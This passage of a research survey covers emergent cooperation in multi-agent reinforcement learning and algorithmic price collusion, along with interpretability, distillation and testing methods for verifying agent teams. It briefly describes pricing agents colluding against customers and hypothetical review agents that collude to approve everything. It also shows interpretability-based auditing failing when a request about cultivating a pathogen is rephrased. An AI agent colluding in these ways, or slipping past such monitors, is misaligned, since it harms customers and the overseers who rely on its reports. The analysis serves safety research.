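Whether a cooperative equilibrium exists at all can depend on a detail such as whether the game has a known last round. If it does, defecting is best in that round, therefore also in the one before, and so on back to the start. Bertrand and colleagues point out that the cooperative equilibria need an endless game. Weis and colleagues used games that always lasted 100 rounds, so cooperation in them is not strictly an equilibrium. They argue that 100 rounds are enough for networks this small to behave as if the game were endless, but a more capable agent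 might learn to keep track of the rounds and defect as the last one approaches.

Weis and colleagues also prove that PPI training has an equilibrium, under assumptions about continuity and the space of possible weights. At this equilibrium, small changes to an agent's weights would not improve its predictions of the play it takes part in. The proof does not establish that the agents cooperate there or that training reaches it.

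Bertrand and colleagues prove that training reaches cooperation, but for a much simpler learner. Two copies of a Q-learner share one table, remember only the last round and start out defecting. Each round of mutual defection lowers the estimated value of defecting towards its true level, while the estimate for cooperating stays at its starting value because neither copy tries it. If that starting value is optimistic enough, cooperating eventually looks better, and after an intermediate phase the agents settle on win-stay, lose-shift. The theorem requires initial estimates within a particular range, and in simulations that violated any one of its conditions on those estimates, the agents did not reach this strategy. A version of the theorem that allows exploration holds with high probability if the learning steps are small and exploration is rare. At 20% exploration, none of the simulated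 runs reached cooperation. The proof also assumes that the agents are copies of each other, so it does not cover a team whose members have learned different roles.

Learning can fail even when the incentives stay the same. Multiplying all payoffs by ten can greatly affect an agent that learns, even though it leaves $(T-R)/(T-P)$ unchanged and so shouldn't matter to an agent that reasons about the game. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which agents learn to reward each other for helpful behaviour. It produced high cooperation with the original payoffs, but the cooperation disappeared when they rescaled the payoffs. Their own method, in which agents exchange differences in reward, kept cooperation in both cases. They prove that it makes cooperating individually rational in the prisoner's dilemma, but state that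 this does not guarantee that learning converges.

Patience, which helps in every row of the table, can also make learning unstable. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026), Geng, Chen and colleagues study a competitive game in which agents learn without exploration. As the agents give more weight to the future, their policies go from regular cycles to chaos. Exploration stabilizes the policies, and in a prisoner's dilemma with a changing environment, an intermediate amount can lead agents to cooperate from any starting point.

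### What the trained policies actually do

Researchers can use an explanation of why cooperation emerged to predict how the trained policies will respond to events once their weights are frozen. If the policies are small enough, researchers can check the prediction exactly. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) does this for two simulated sellers that set prices by Q-learning. The game resembles a prisoner's dilemma, with a high price as cooperation and undercutting as defection. Each seller picks one of 15 prices after seeing both prices from the previous period, so there are 225 states. Across 1,024 trained pairs, prices settled at about 1.78 on average, compared with about 1.47 under ordinary competition and about 1.93 under monopoly.

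Calvano and colleagues, whose 2020 experiment this replicates, attributed such prices to punishment. When they forced one seller to undercut for a single period, the rival cut its price too, and then both prices recovered. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same pattern in nearly all of their pairs. But when they forced a seller to raise its price instead, the rival still cut its own in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In 914 pairs, the frozen policies led back to the same prices or price cycle from all 225 states, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance.

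The punishment also wasn't an effective deterrent. Undercutting for one period was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as the explanation predicts. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed the best possible deviation against each frozen partner and found that it raised profits by 17.5% on average. The sellers kept their prices high because they had stopped trying alternatives, even when those would have earned more.

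Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trained more advanced neural pricing agents that can reach collusion in about 50,000 periods, compared with roughly a million for Q-learning. In 36% of simulations, learned punishments made one-period deviations unprofitable. Frick takes this to mean that the high prices are mutual best responses, but the Q-learning pairs usually passed a one-period test too, and almost all of them still had a profitable deviation. Frick also stresses that reinforcement learners in such a market are not generally guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium, or even to a stable, useful policy.

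Checking 225 states is easy, but a 100-round prisoner's dilemma has $4^{100}$ possible courses of play, about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$, and the networks that Weis and colleagues trained can respond differently to each. Cooperation averaged over ten seeds mostly reflects the courses that agents usually take, so we learn very little from it about the rest, such as what an agent does after a partner cooperates for 60 rounds and then defects twice.

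The ablations don't fill this gap, because they changed the conditions of training. Agents that always knew who they were facing learned to defect. This doesn't show that agents that learned to cooperate without that information would start defecting if they received it later, with their weights frozen. They might ignore the new input or react to it in a way unrelated to the explanation. Finding out would require running that experiment on the trained agents.

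In one such experiment, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen sellers from different training runs. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.669 to 0.134, a drop of 80%. The sellers' policies had not changed, so their cooperation had depended on which sellers were paired.

### Cooperation at someone else's expense

The remaining statement, that following the equilibrium is safe, can be false even if everything else holds. Players who cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma benefit each other, but the payoffs leave out everyone else, such as customers who pay a higher price when sellers cooperate. Bertrand and colleagues observe that economists regard cooperation between sellers as harmful and often illegal, while researchers in reinforcement learning usually treat cooperation as the goal. Their theorem about win-stay, lose-shift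 applies whether the cooperation is harmful or desirable.

A specification makes the difference visible. Suppose a regulator requires that the average price never exceed 1.6:

$$\Box\,\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(p_1 + p_2) \le 1.6\right).$$

A typical pair of sellers in the experiment violates this safety property, and their stable cooperation makes the problem worse because they return to their high prices after a disturbance.

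There is evidence of this outside simulations. Frick cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which margins rose by almost a third when two nearby competitors both adopted pricing algorithms but did not change significantly when only one did. This is consistent with collusion, although the study measured margins, not the algorithms' reasoning. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that antitrust law generally requires an agreement, and sellers that learned to keep prices high may never have made one.

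Ruling out one cause doesn't rule out the harm, either. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds prices above the competitive level with much simpler software, which uses no punishments or learned threats. It estimates demand from a flawed model and then sets the best price for that estimate. A regulator who assumes that algorithms unable to retaliate are harmless might therefore miss this kind of harm.

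The same problem can arise outside markets. Two software agents that review each other's work could earn more by approving everything, and fully explaining how they learned to do this would not make their approvals trustworthy. To judge whether their cooperation is acceptable, someone has to specify separately how good the approved work must be.

### Conditions to preserve and watch

Explanations of origin do give developers a list of things to keep constant, or at least to monitor, if they want cooperation to last. The experiments and conditions above suggest these:

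- Training partners should stay varied, and their identities hidden, if the cooperation arose in the way that Weis and colleagues describe.
- The weight on future rewards should stay above the relevant threshold. Where $\gamma$ reflects the chance of meeting again, replacing agents more often lowers it.
- Agents should be able to see reputations often enough, where cooperation depends on them.
- Groups should stay small enough for each agent's defection to matter.
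- The exploration rate, the batch size and the scale of the rewards should stay near the values that worked, for as long as the agents keep learning.

Some of these are easy to overlook. For example, an engineer might add the sender's name to every message to make debugging easier. Retraining the agents would then reproduce the ablation in which agents knew their partners and ended up defecting. Other items have numerical thresholds. In the table's reputation example, cooperation needs $\gamma q > 0.2$, so if a privacy rule cut $q$ from 0.9 to 0.2, no discount factor would be high enough. In the group example, four agents can sustain cooperation but five can't. These thresholds come from simple games, so for a real team they are more useful as a guide to what to measure than as limits to rely on.

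Where cooperation is harmful, the same list shows what to disrupt. Re-pairing sellers whose learning had been turned off removed most of the collusion, but the effect may not last if sellers can still learn. When Calvano and colleagues re-paired sellers that could still learn, the collusive profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20% of the maximum, then partly recovered as the new partners adapted to each other.

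## Can a readable account of the trained policies be turned into a proof?

An explanation of what the trained networks compute has an advantage over an explanation of how they came to cooperate, because it describes the policies that will run. If developers could write down the rule each robot uses to decide whether to wait or advance at the doorway, a verifier could analyse that rule instead of the network's weights. The hard part is accounting for any of the network's behaviour that the rule leaves out.

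### How understanding shortens a proof

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use a network's weights and internal activity to work out which algorithm it has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used it in proofs about 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each had learned to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The aim was to prove that a network's accuracy is at least $b$, with $b$ as high as possible and the computation needed for the proof as short as possible.

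Brute force gives the best possible $b$. A program runs the network on all $64^4$ inputs, about 16.8 million, and counts the correct answers. This takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations, and adding a fifth number to the input would multiply the number of cases by 64.

Gross and colleagues inspected the weights to find a shorter proof. The attention weight on a number grows about 3.4-fold each time the number increases by one, and the networks copy the number with the most attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Because the output depends on a weighted average over the four numbers, a network that is right on certain simpler inputs must also be right on inputs that combine them. For the input 12, 50, 7, 31, the simpler inputs include 12, 50, 12, 31 and 7, 50, 7, 31. A proof that checks only inputs with at most three different numbers is about four million times shorter than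 a brute-force proof and still guarantees 95.3% accuracy.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average over 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about numbers well below the largest | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

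The guarantee falls because the proof must assume the most harmful values for everything the explanation doesn't specify. In the last row, for example, two terms depend on the same number, but the proof minimises them separately, so it combines worst cases that occur at different values of that number.

This makes proofs useful for grading explanations. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues got tighter bounds for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. Such a test is needed because seemingly valid explanations can conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two research groups whose seemingly valid explanations of the same model contradict each other. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) converted its own explanation and earlier ones into proofs about accuracy, and the new explanation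 gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs.

A bound on average accuracy is still much weaker than a safety property. The 95.3% bound allows errors on up to about 790,000 inputs, although the networks make only about 13,000 errors on average. Either number would be too high if a single error could cause a collision.

### Errors that compound

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues found is what they call compounding structureless errors. The networks compute attention by multiplying several matrices. In the product, the pattern "larger numbers get more attention" is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so replacing the whole product with that pattern causes little error. But multiplying the matrices is part of the work a short proof is supposed to avoid. When they simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error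 bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the accuracy guarantee trivial.

For example, if 100 errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their total is typically around 10 in size. Without an explanation of why the signs vary, a proof must allow for a total as large as 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why a network's errors don't accumulate, even when we can see that they don't.

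The problem should be worse for a team, since a 200-step run with five agents is a chain of 1,000 network decisions, each of them partly unexplained. The toy transformer also had only one layer and lacked components that most larger networks contain. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still describes mechanistic interpretability as largely qualitative, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it.

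### A drone team as a set of decision trees

Another option is to accept an approximation from the start and measure how good it is. Farooq and Iqbal (2026) did this for simulated drones in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. Some verifiers work directly on neural networks, but Farooq and Iqbal consider that intractable for a team that communicates. They distilled each drone's policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

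In the main experiment, five drones move on a 20 × 20 grid and try to capture three stationary targets within 200 steps. At each step a drone stays put or moves one cell, and it sends one of 128 message codes to drones within eight cells. The drones earn 10 points per target and 100 for capturing all three, and they lose 1 point for a collision and 0.01 for each step.

Trees that used only the 14 numbers in a drone's raw observation chose the same action as the network 78.2% of the time. Farooq and Iqbal therefore designed 50 features for the trees. Spatial features, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised agreement with the network to 89.4%. Adding message features raised it to 94.7%, and adding task features, such as the time remaining, raised it to 97.9%. They measured agreement on 20,000 decisions held out from training. Each tree contains about 1,800 tests on these features,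 so a person can realistically read only parts of it. For audits, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting the 8 to 15 tests that lead to collision-prone decisions.

They then translated the trees into the language of PRISM, a model checker that computes probabilities. They had to restate every question in the trees using whole numbers. For example, "Is the distance at most 3.5?" became "Is the squared distance at most 12?", which is equivalent on a grid. To represent the trees' mistakes, the PRISM model has a probability $p$ of taking the action given by a branch of the tree, and otherwise picks another action at random. Here $p$ is the rate at which the network agreed with that branch on held-out data.

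A joint model of five drones would be too large, so they checked pairs. A collision means two drones in the same cell, so the probability of any collision is at most the sum over all pairs:

$$P(\text{any collision}) \le \sum_{i<j} P(i \text{ and } j \text{ collide}).$$

This is the union bound, a theorem that holds however the collisions are related. Five drones form 10 pairs and seven form 21. But each pair's behavior also depends on the other drones, which Farooq and Iqbal represented as random processes. They estimated the probabilities for these processes from 1,000 simulated runs, so the numbers that go into the union bound are also estimates.

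The model met 16 of the 18 specified properties, including all five about safety. The probability of a collision was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%, and the probability of leaving the permitted area was 2.1%, against a limit of 5%. The drones kept a minimum distance throughout with probability 97.2%, above the required 95%. Two drones that swap neighbouring cells are never in the same cell at once, so the collision property doesn't detect the swap, but the distance property does. The model failed two properties because the drones captured all targets in time with probability 43.8%, below the required 50%, and divided into distinct roles with probability 68.8%, below the required 75%. The roles were inferred from the drones' behavior because none had been assigned.

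### From the trees back to the networks

All of these probabilities describe the model in PRISM, and the drones run the neural policies. Farooq and Iqbal state a bound that connects the trees with the networks. Suppose the trees and the networks start from the same state and face the same random events. Their runs are identical until the first step at which they choose different actions. If the networks collide in a run where the trees don't, there must have been such a step. With $\hat p$ for the trees' collision probability, $\varepsilon$ for the probability of disagreement in one step and $H$ for the number of steps, the networks' collision probability $p_\theta$ satisfies

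$$p_\theta \le \hat p + H\varepsilon.$$

With the values from the experiment, this gives

$$0.003 + 200 \times 0.021 = 4.203.$$

As Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge, the bound gives no information, because every probability is at most 1. A sharper calculation of the same kind wouldn't help, because if disagreements were independent from step to step, about 98.6% of runs would contain at least one.

To prove the 1% limit with this bound, the disagreement rate would have to be at most

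$$\varepsilon \le \frac{0.01 - 0.003}{200} = 0.000035,$$

which is a fidelity of 99.9965%, or one disagreement in about 28,600 decisions. Even measuring that is demanding. The 20,000 held-out decisions would contain 0.7 disagreements on average, and it would take about 85,600 independent decisions without a single disagreement to establish the rate with 95% confidence. Larger trees don't come close. Going from 15 levels of questions to 20 raises the number of questions from about 1,800 to 4,200, but raises fidelity only from 97.9% to 98.3%.

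The actual requirement is stricter, because $\varepsilon$ has to cover the whole team. The two runs diverge if even one drone moves differently, but Farooq and Iqbal define fidelity for a single agent and use that figure in the bound. With five drones, the chance that at least one tree disagrees in a given step ranges from 2.1%, if the errors always coincide, to 10.5%, if they never do. A guarantee has to allow for 10.5%, so the bound becomes $0.003 + 200 \times 0.105 = 21.003$, and the fidelity each agent needs rises to 99.9993%.

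The bound would cover only distillation, not the random replacement actions or the estimated behavior of the other drones, both of which affected the 0.3% figure.

### What the simulations support

Farooq and Iqbal rely on simulation instead of the bound. They ran the original neural policies for 10,000 episodes and compared the results with the tree model on six properties.

| Property | Tree model | Neural policies | Difference, in points | Stated 95% interval |
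|---|---|---|---|---|
| A collision occurs | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | ±0.09 |
| A drone leaves the area | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | ±0.26 |
| Minimum distance kept | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | ±0.29 |
| At least one target captured | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 | ±0.25 |
| All targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | ±0.98 |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 | ±0.68 |

They write that the safety deviations are all within the 95% confidence intervals, but in the table every difference, for safety or otherwise, is larger than its interval. The tree model and the networks therefore seem to differ by more than sampling noise. All six differences favour the networks, so the tree model was pessimistic in each case, which is the better way for a safety check to be wrong. But nothing guarantees that the model is also pessimistic for the other twelve properties.

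A second claim concerns the estimated behavior of the other drones. Farooq and Iqbal put the error from this source at no more than 0.08 percentage points per pair. For seven drones they multiply by 21 pairs to get 1.68 points, and conclude that the total stays well below the 1% limit. But the estimate for seven drones was already 0.41%, and

$$0.41 + 21 \times 0.08 = 2.09,$$

which is about twice the limit. Even five drones, with ten pairs, would reach 1.1%. The 0.08 may itself be too pessimistic as a figure per pair, because it appears to come from a test in which halving the calibration data moved the collision probability of the whole team by that amount. In that case multiplying it by 21 makes no sense. Either way, a shift observed in one test is not a worst-case bound. Farooq and Iqbal suggest replacing the estimated probabilities with intervals, which they expect would raise the collision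 figure for five drones to about 0.8%, still under the limit.

If the trees' results need simulations of the networks to back them up, those simulations can be used directly to test whether the collision probability is below 1%, and the tree model adds very little. An observed rate of 0.2% would be 20 collisions in 10,000 episodes, for which the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval ends at about 0.31%. That is a statistical guarantee about the neural policies themselves, valid for the simulator and its random starting positions, and it doesn't require trees, a union bound or assumptions about neighbours.

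The trees are more useful for other questions. They can help to explain a failure. The part of the trees that governs roles did not check which drone was assigned to which target, which fits with the weak division of labour. A model checker can also search for the worst starting position, whereas random simulation mostly shows the average, though Farooq and Iqbal computed averages too. If the developers installed the trees on the drones in place of the networks, the transfer problem would disappear, but the drones would probably perform somewhat worse, judging by the 43.8% and 48.2% for capturing all targets. Farooq and Iqbal could check the joint model for three drones without splitting it into pairs, so a proof about the running controllers on this grid looks feasible for a team of that size.

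### Proving that two models agree

Fidelity is an average over sampled situations. A stronger approach is to prove that the readable model and the network agree throughout a region of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) does this for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components thought to produce a particular behavior. A verifier tries to prove that, for every input in the region, the outputs of the circuit and the full network differ by at most a tolerance $\delta$. On small image networks, this method produced circuits with proven agreement, while circuits selected by testing sampled inputs could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input.

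No proof could show that the drones' trees and networks agree in every situation, because they disagree 2.1% of the time. But a proof might not need to cover every situation. According to Farooq and Iqbal, 68% of the disagreements occurred where at least three other drones were within communication range, and only 7% where another drone was within two cells. If a verifier proved that the trees and networks agree in every situation close to a collision, and that the trees avoid a collision from every such situation, then disagreements elsewhere could not cause one. Counting the nearby disagreements isn't enough, because a wrong move far from other drones can lead to a dangerous position later.

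Agreement is much harder to prove for language models. Researchers often interpret them with a replacement network, which imitates one layer of the model using a small number of active features, each with a label such as "pathogen". Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether these features stay the same when the wording changes, using five families of small models. They measured the overlap between the 20 strongest features before and after the change, dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. Replacing a single word with a synonym reduced the overlap from 1 to between 0.27 and 0.70 in the worst-affected layer, depending on the model. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to between 0.05 and 0.38. In their example, the features of a request about cultivating a pathogen changed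 to features about workplace culture, so an auditor reading the labels would have let the request through.

Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to bound how far a replacement network can be from the layer it imitates, over a set of inputs that includes synonym substitutions. In GPT-2, an early language model, the gap grew in later layers. Attacks also found large gaps there, so loose bounds were not the only cause. Retraining one replacement network to also minimize the verifier's bound cut the bound by about 90%, but only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed in place. Some of that instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction in 21% of the single-synonym tests. The proofs also cover only one layer at a time, because the verifiers do not yet scale to the whole model.

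### Disagreement between agents as a guide to testing

An explanation that is too weak for a proof can still help testers decide where to look. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the agents' own predictions of reward. (This is Dennis Gross; Jason Gross led the work on compact proofs.) In their teams, each agent has a function $Q_i$ that estimates the total future reward for each action, given its observation $o_i$. Agents that share a reward should expect roughly the same total. If one robot at the doorway expects 60 points and the other expects −400, at least one of them is badly wrong. The total disagreement in state $s$ is

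$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \left| \max_a Q_i(o_i,a) - \max_a Q_j(o_j,a) \right|.$$

Their method, DisQ, computes $D$ for a possible starting state and runs the test only if $D$ exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that about one random start in ten passes. Rejecting a start takes one evaluation of each agent's network and no simulation.

Gross and colleagues tried this in four simulated environments, with agents that either shared one network or had separate ones. They generated starting states at random or with a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the starting states that led to the lowest rewards. A run counted as a failure if its reward was among roughly the lowest 5% for that team under random testing. Each method was limited to 1,000 episodes, and every experiment was repeated 25 times. The table gives the share of executed tests that failed in four of the sixteen configurations,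 chosen to include good and bad results.

| Team | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker guiding a listener, separate networks | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Two agents covering landmarks, separate networks | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Three agents covering landmarks, shared network | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| Knight and wizard fighting zombies, separate networks | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 5.5% |

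In the first row, the genetic algorithm with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 runs, while random testing needed 25,000 runs to find 1,250. DisQ improved on random testing in most configurations, but it made both methods worse in the third row and made no practical difference against the zombies. The agents' starting positions accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in reward in the zombie game, so a method that uses only those positions has almost no information about the outcome. Poorly trained agents are another problem, because their estimates are unreliable. For one shared network that had completed a tenth of its training, random starts selected with DisQ failed in 2.7% of runs, compared with 5.0% without it.

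Many failed runs do not start with a large disagreement. In the landmark task, when the two agents had separate networks, 22% of failed runs had a large disagreement in the first state, 59% developed one later and 18% never had one. When the agents shared a network, 74% of failed runs never had one. With separate networks, monitoring $D$ throughout a run might catch more failures than checking only the first state, since $D$ exceeded the threshold at some point in 82% of failed runs and 38% of the others. With a shared network, the two rates were nearly equal, at 26% and 25%.

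Agents' estimates may also differ when nothing is wrong. One robot might expect a lower reward because its camera shows an obstacle that the other robot can't see. And the method requires each agent to estimate the team's whole reward. Under value decomposition, the agents' scores only have to add up to the right total, so a difference between them need not reflect any disagreement about the team's reward.

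The agents' disagreement about expected reward is less convincing as an explanation of why a particular run failed. In the first of two cases that Gross and colleagues examined, both agents expected a reward of about −40, their estimates differed by 4.5, and the actual reward was −83. Their shared error was almost ten times as large as their disagreement, so mismatched expectations explain little of the shortfall. Low reward also doesn't reliably indicate danger. For the two landmark agents with separate networks, collisions occurred in 48% of the failures but also in 22% of the other runs.

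DisQ deliberately picks suspicious starts, so its 22.7% does not estimate how often the team would fail in use. The rejected starts can't be counted as safe either, because most of them were never run.

### How faithful are explanations of agent teams?

There are no known correct explanations of what a trained team is doing against which to check a proposed one. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found few applications of interpretability to such teams, and give this lack as a reason to develop better evaluation methods. Researchers have so far used various substitutes for known correct explanations.

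One way to judge an explanation is by whether people find it helpful. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) summarise the order in which a team does its tasks and which agents cooperate on them, and answer questions such as why an agent did not do something. In their user studies, people who received these explanations answered questions better and were more satisfied. This is good evidence that the explanations are understandable, but a clear summary could still leave out the rare situation in which two agents collide, which a safety argument would need to cover.

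Another substitute is to remove parts of the team's communication and see what changes. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar, 2025) tested three tools that identify the most influential links between agents. If an explanation is right, the agents' actions should barely change when only those links are kept, and change a lot when they are cut. In teams of three to five agents, the tool that could only keep or drop a link did worse than those that gave each link a weight. Kailas and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that encouraged each agent to concentrate on a few teammates. After this change, reading off the agents' attention weights gave the best explanations in all three tasks, with little loss in performance.

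A faithful explanation can still describe an unsafe team. In one of those tasks, agents had to pass through a narrow gap in a wall. The trained teams usually reached the other side, but in five of the six configurations they hit an obstacle in essentially every run.

In *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) made one agent take bad actions and tested whether their method could identify it. This can be difficult because a sensitive teammate may show signs of trouble before the agent that caused it. The method first flags the agent whose policy becomes unusually sensitive to small changes in its observations, then traces the influence of other agents back from there. It identified the right agent in 88.2% to 99.4% of cases, depending on the task and training algorithm.

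They also tested the influence scores behind the tracing. In each pair of simulated runs, they disrupted the same agent once when its calculated influence on a teammate was high and growing, and once when it was low. If the scores had no predictive value, the high-influence disruption would cause the longer instability in about half the pairs. It did so in 71% to 82% of pairs in a navigation task, but in only 55% to 60% in a combat game based on StarCraft II. The method was therefore much better at identifying the source of a failure than at predicting when a disturbance would spread.

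Shefin and colleagues assume that every failure starts with a single agent. This assumption fits an attack or a broken sensor, but not the two agents that blocked each other at the doorway, because neither had malfunctioned.

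## What do roles and duties set from above guarantee?

Explaining a trained policy means trying to recover a convention after training has produced it. Designers can also set the convention in advance, for example by making it a team rule which robot yields at the doorway. Programmers of multi-agent systems did this long before most agents learned from rewards. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the social laws that Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed in 1995. Under these laws, a designer restricted the actions of all agents to rule out bad joint outcomes, but left each agent free to choose among the remaining actions.

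Later models added a division of labour. The main one for learned teams is MOISE+. *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2002) introduced it for hand-programmed agents. MOISE+ is organisation-centred, meaning that the organisation comes first and agents join it by accepting roles. In an agent-centred system, any organisation develops from what the agents do, as when two robots learn the yielding convention.

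### A soccer team in three parts

Hübner and colleagues explain MOISE+ with a soccer team. The structural part lists the roles, such as goalkeeper, back, middle, attacker, leader and coach, and arranges them in groups. The team needs one defence group, one attack group, one leader, and one or two coaches. An agent may hold two roles only if the designers declare them compatible, as they do for leader and back. Links between roles determine which agents may know about, communicate with or command which others. Roles inherit these links. An attacker is a kind of player, so a coach with authority over players also has authority over attackers.

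The functional part breaks the team's goal into smaller ones. To score, the team has to bring the ball to midfield, move it into the attack field and kick it at the opponent's goal. Plans combine goals in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives. Designers group goals into missions, and an agent that commits to a mission commits to all its goals. For example, exactly one agent has to commit to mission $m_2$, which is to have the ball as left middle and pass it to a left attacker.

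Each plan can also have a success rate, because completing every step doesn't always achieve the goal. In the example, the rate is 0.8 for the overall plan and 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5 for its three stages. If failures are independent, a team that completes every basic step scores only about 25% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.5$).

The deontic part connects roles to missions through permissions and obligations:

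$$\text{per}(\text{goalkeeper},\, m_7,\, \text{Any}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{obl}(\text{middle},\, m_2,\, \text{Any}).$$

The goalkeeper may commit to $m_7$, the mission of starting a scoring attempt, at any time. Once an attempt is under way, an agent in the middle role must commit to $m_2$. Any agent obliged to commit to a mission is also permitted to do so.

Hübner and colleagues did not present this as a guarantee of good behaviour. They write $E$ for the behaviours that are possible in the environment, $S$ for those that the structure allows, and $P$ for those that serve the team's purpose. The structure is supposed to bring $E \cap S$ closer to $P$. A guarantee would need

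$$E \cap S \subseteq P,$$

but in their model it is up to the agents to get from allowed behaviour to useful behaviour. They also state that their paper does not cover how agents will, or won't, follow the norms.

### Two ways to make agents comply

In *Organisational Programming*, Hübner (2009) lists regimentation and enforcement among the ways to hold agents to a specification. Regimentation makes a forbidden action impossible, like a turnstile that stays locked without a ticket. Enforcement leaves the action possible but monitors agents and sanctions violations, like a ticket inspector who issues fines. *Multi-Agent Organizational Model for eContracting* extended MOISE+ with sanctions for agents that break the terms of electronic contracts.

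Hand-programmed agents can also comply deliberately. Moise, the software project based on the model, provides both a specification that agents can consult when deciding what to do and a platform that enforces the specification. *An Investigation of the Advantages of Organization-Centered Multi-Agent Systems* (2010) describes a version for agents written in the programming language Jason. A neural policy that takes in camera images cannot consult a list of obligations this way, so designers have to translate the list into something that affects the policy's training or actions.

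### Roles as filters and goals as bonuses

Soulé, Jamont and colleagues (2025) provide such a translation, called MOISE+MARL, in *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. It covers roles, missions, permissions and obligations. It has no separate counterparts for links and compatibilities, because Soulé and colleagues regard them as inherent in the roles.

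Suppose robot 2 at the doorway has the role of yielder. The designers write a rule that takes the robot's history and its current camera image and returns a set $A_t$ of permitted actions. If the image shows robot 1 near the opening, $A_t$ might contain only "wait" and "back up". Otherwise it contains all the robot's actions, $A$. The designers can use this rule to filter out actions outside $A_t$ before the robot chooses, or to apply a penalty that lowers the reward whenever the robot takes such an action.

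The designers describe a goal as a pattern, such as "wait at least once, then advance, then see the far room", and training adds a bonus reward when the robot's history contains that pattern. They can write the pattern in a small notation for sequences and repetitions, or as ordinary program code.

The difference between a permission and an obligation lies in the size of the bonus, which training multiplies by

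$$\frac{1}{1 - p + \epsilon},$$

where $p$ is 0 for a permission and 1 for an obligation, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the factor is about 1 for a permission and 100 for an obligation. An obligation is therefore just a very large incentive, and an agent that never discovers how to reach the goal will not fulfil it.

Constraint hardness, a number $ch$ between 0 and 1, sets the balance between filter and penalty. According to the paper's text, the computer draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 at each step, and the agent must choose

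$$a_t \in \begin{cases} A_t & \text{if } u < ch, \\ A & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Training multiplies the penalty by $1 - ch$, where $ch$ is the hardness. At hardness 1 the filter always applies and there is no penalty, and at hardness 0 there is only the penalty. Settings in between give guarantees much closer to those at hardness 0 than one might expect from their values. At hardness 0.99, the filter is off in one step out of 100 on average, so about 87% of 200-step runs include at least one unfiltered step.

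The formula printed in the paper reverses the two cases, making all actions available when $u < ch$. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the reported results fit the rule in the text. But anyone who implemented the formula as printed would get an agent with no safety filter and no penalty at hardness 1, the strictest setting.

### Inferring roles from behaviour

Soulé and colleagues also developed Trajectory-based Evaluation in MOISE+MARL (TEMM) for the reverse task. It searches recorded runs of a trained team for roles and goals that nobody assigned.

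To find roles, TEMM groups agents by the longest sequence of observations and actions that their histories share. If one robot's histories all contain "see the other robot, wait, wait, advance", that sequence characterises its role. To find goals, TEMM builds a graph of the joint observations that successful teams pass through, groups similar paths, and picks out points those paths share. A mission is a set of goals that one or more agents achieve. TEMM infers an obligation if agents in a role achieve only that mission's goals during some period, and a permission if they sometimes achieve other goals.

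Organisational fit is a score based on the gap between the inferred organisation and what the agents did. A high score means that the roles and goals describe the team's behaviour well. A person has to adjust the settings used for the grouping, and Soulé and colleagues recommend that someone also check the inferred roles and goals and remove spurious ones.

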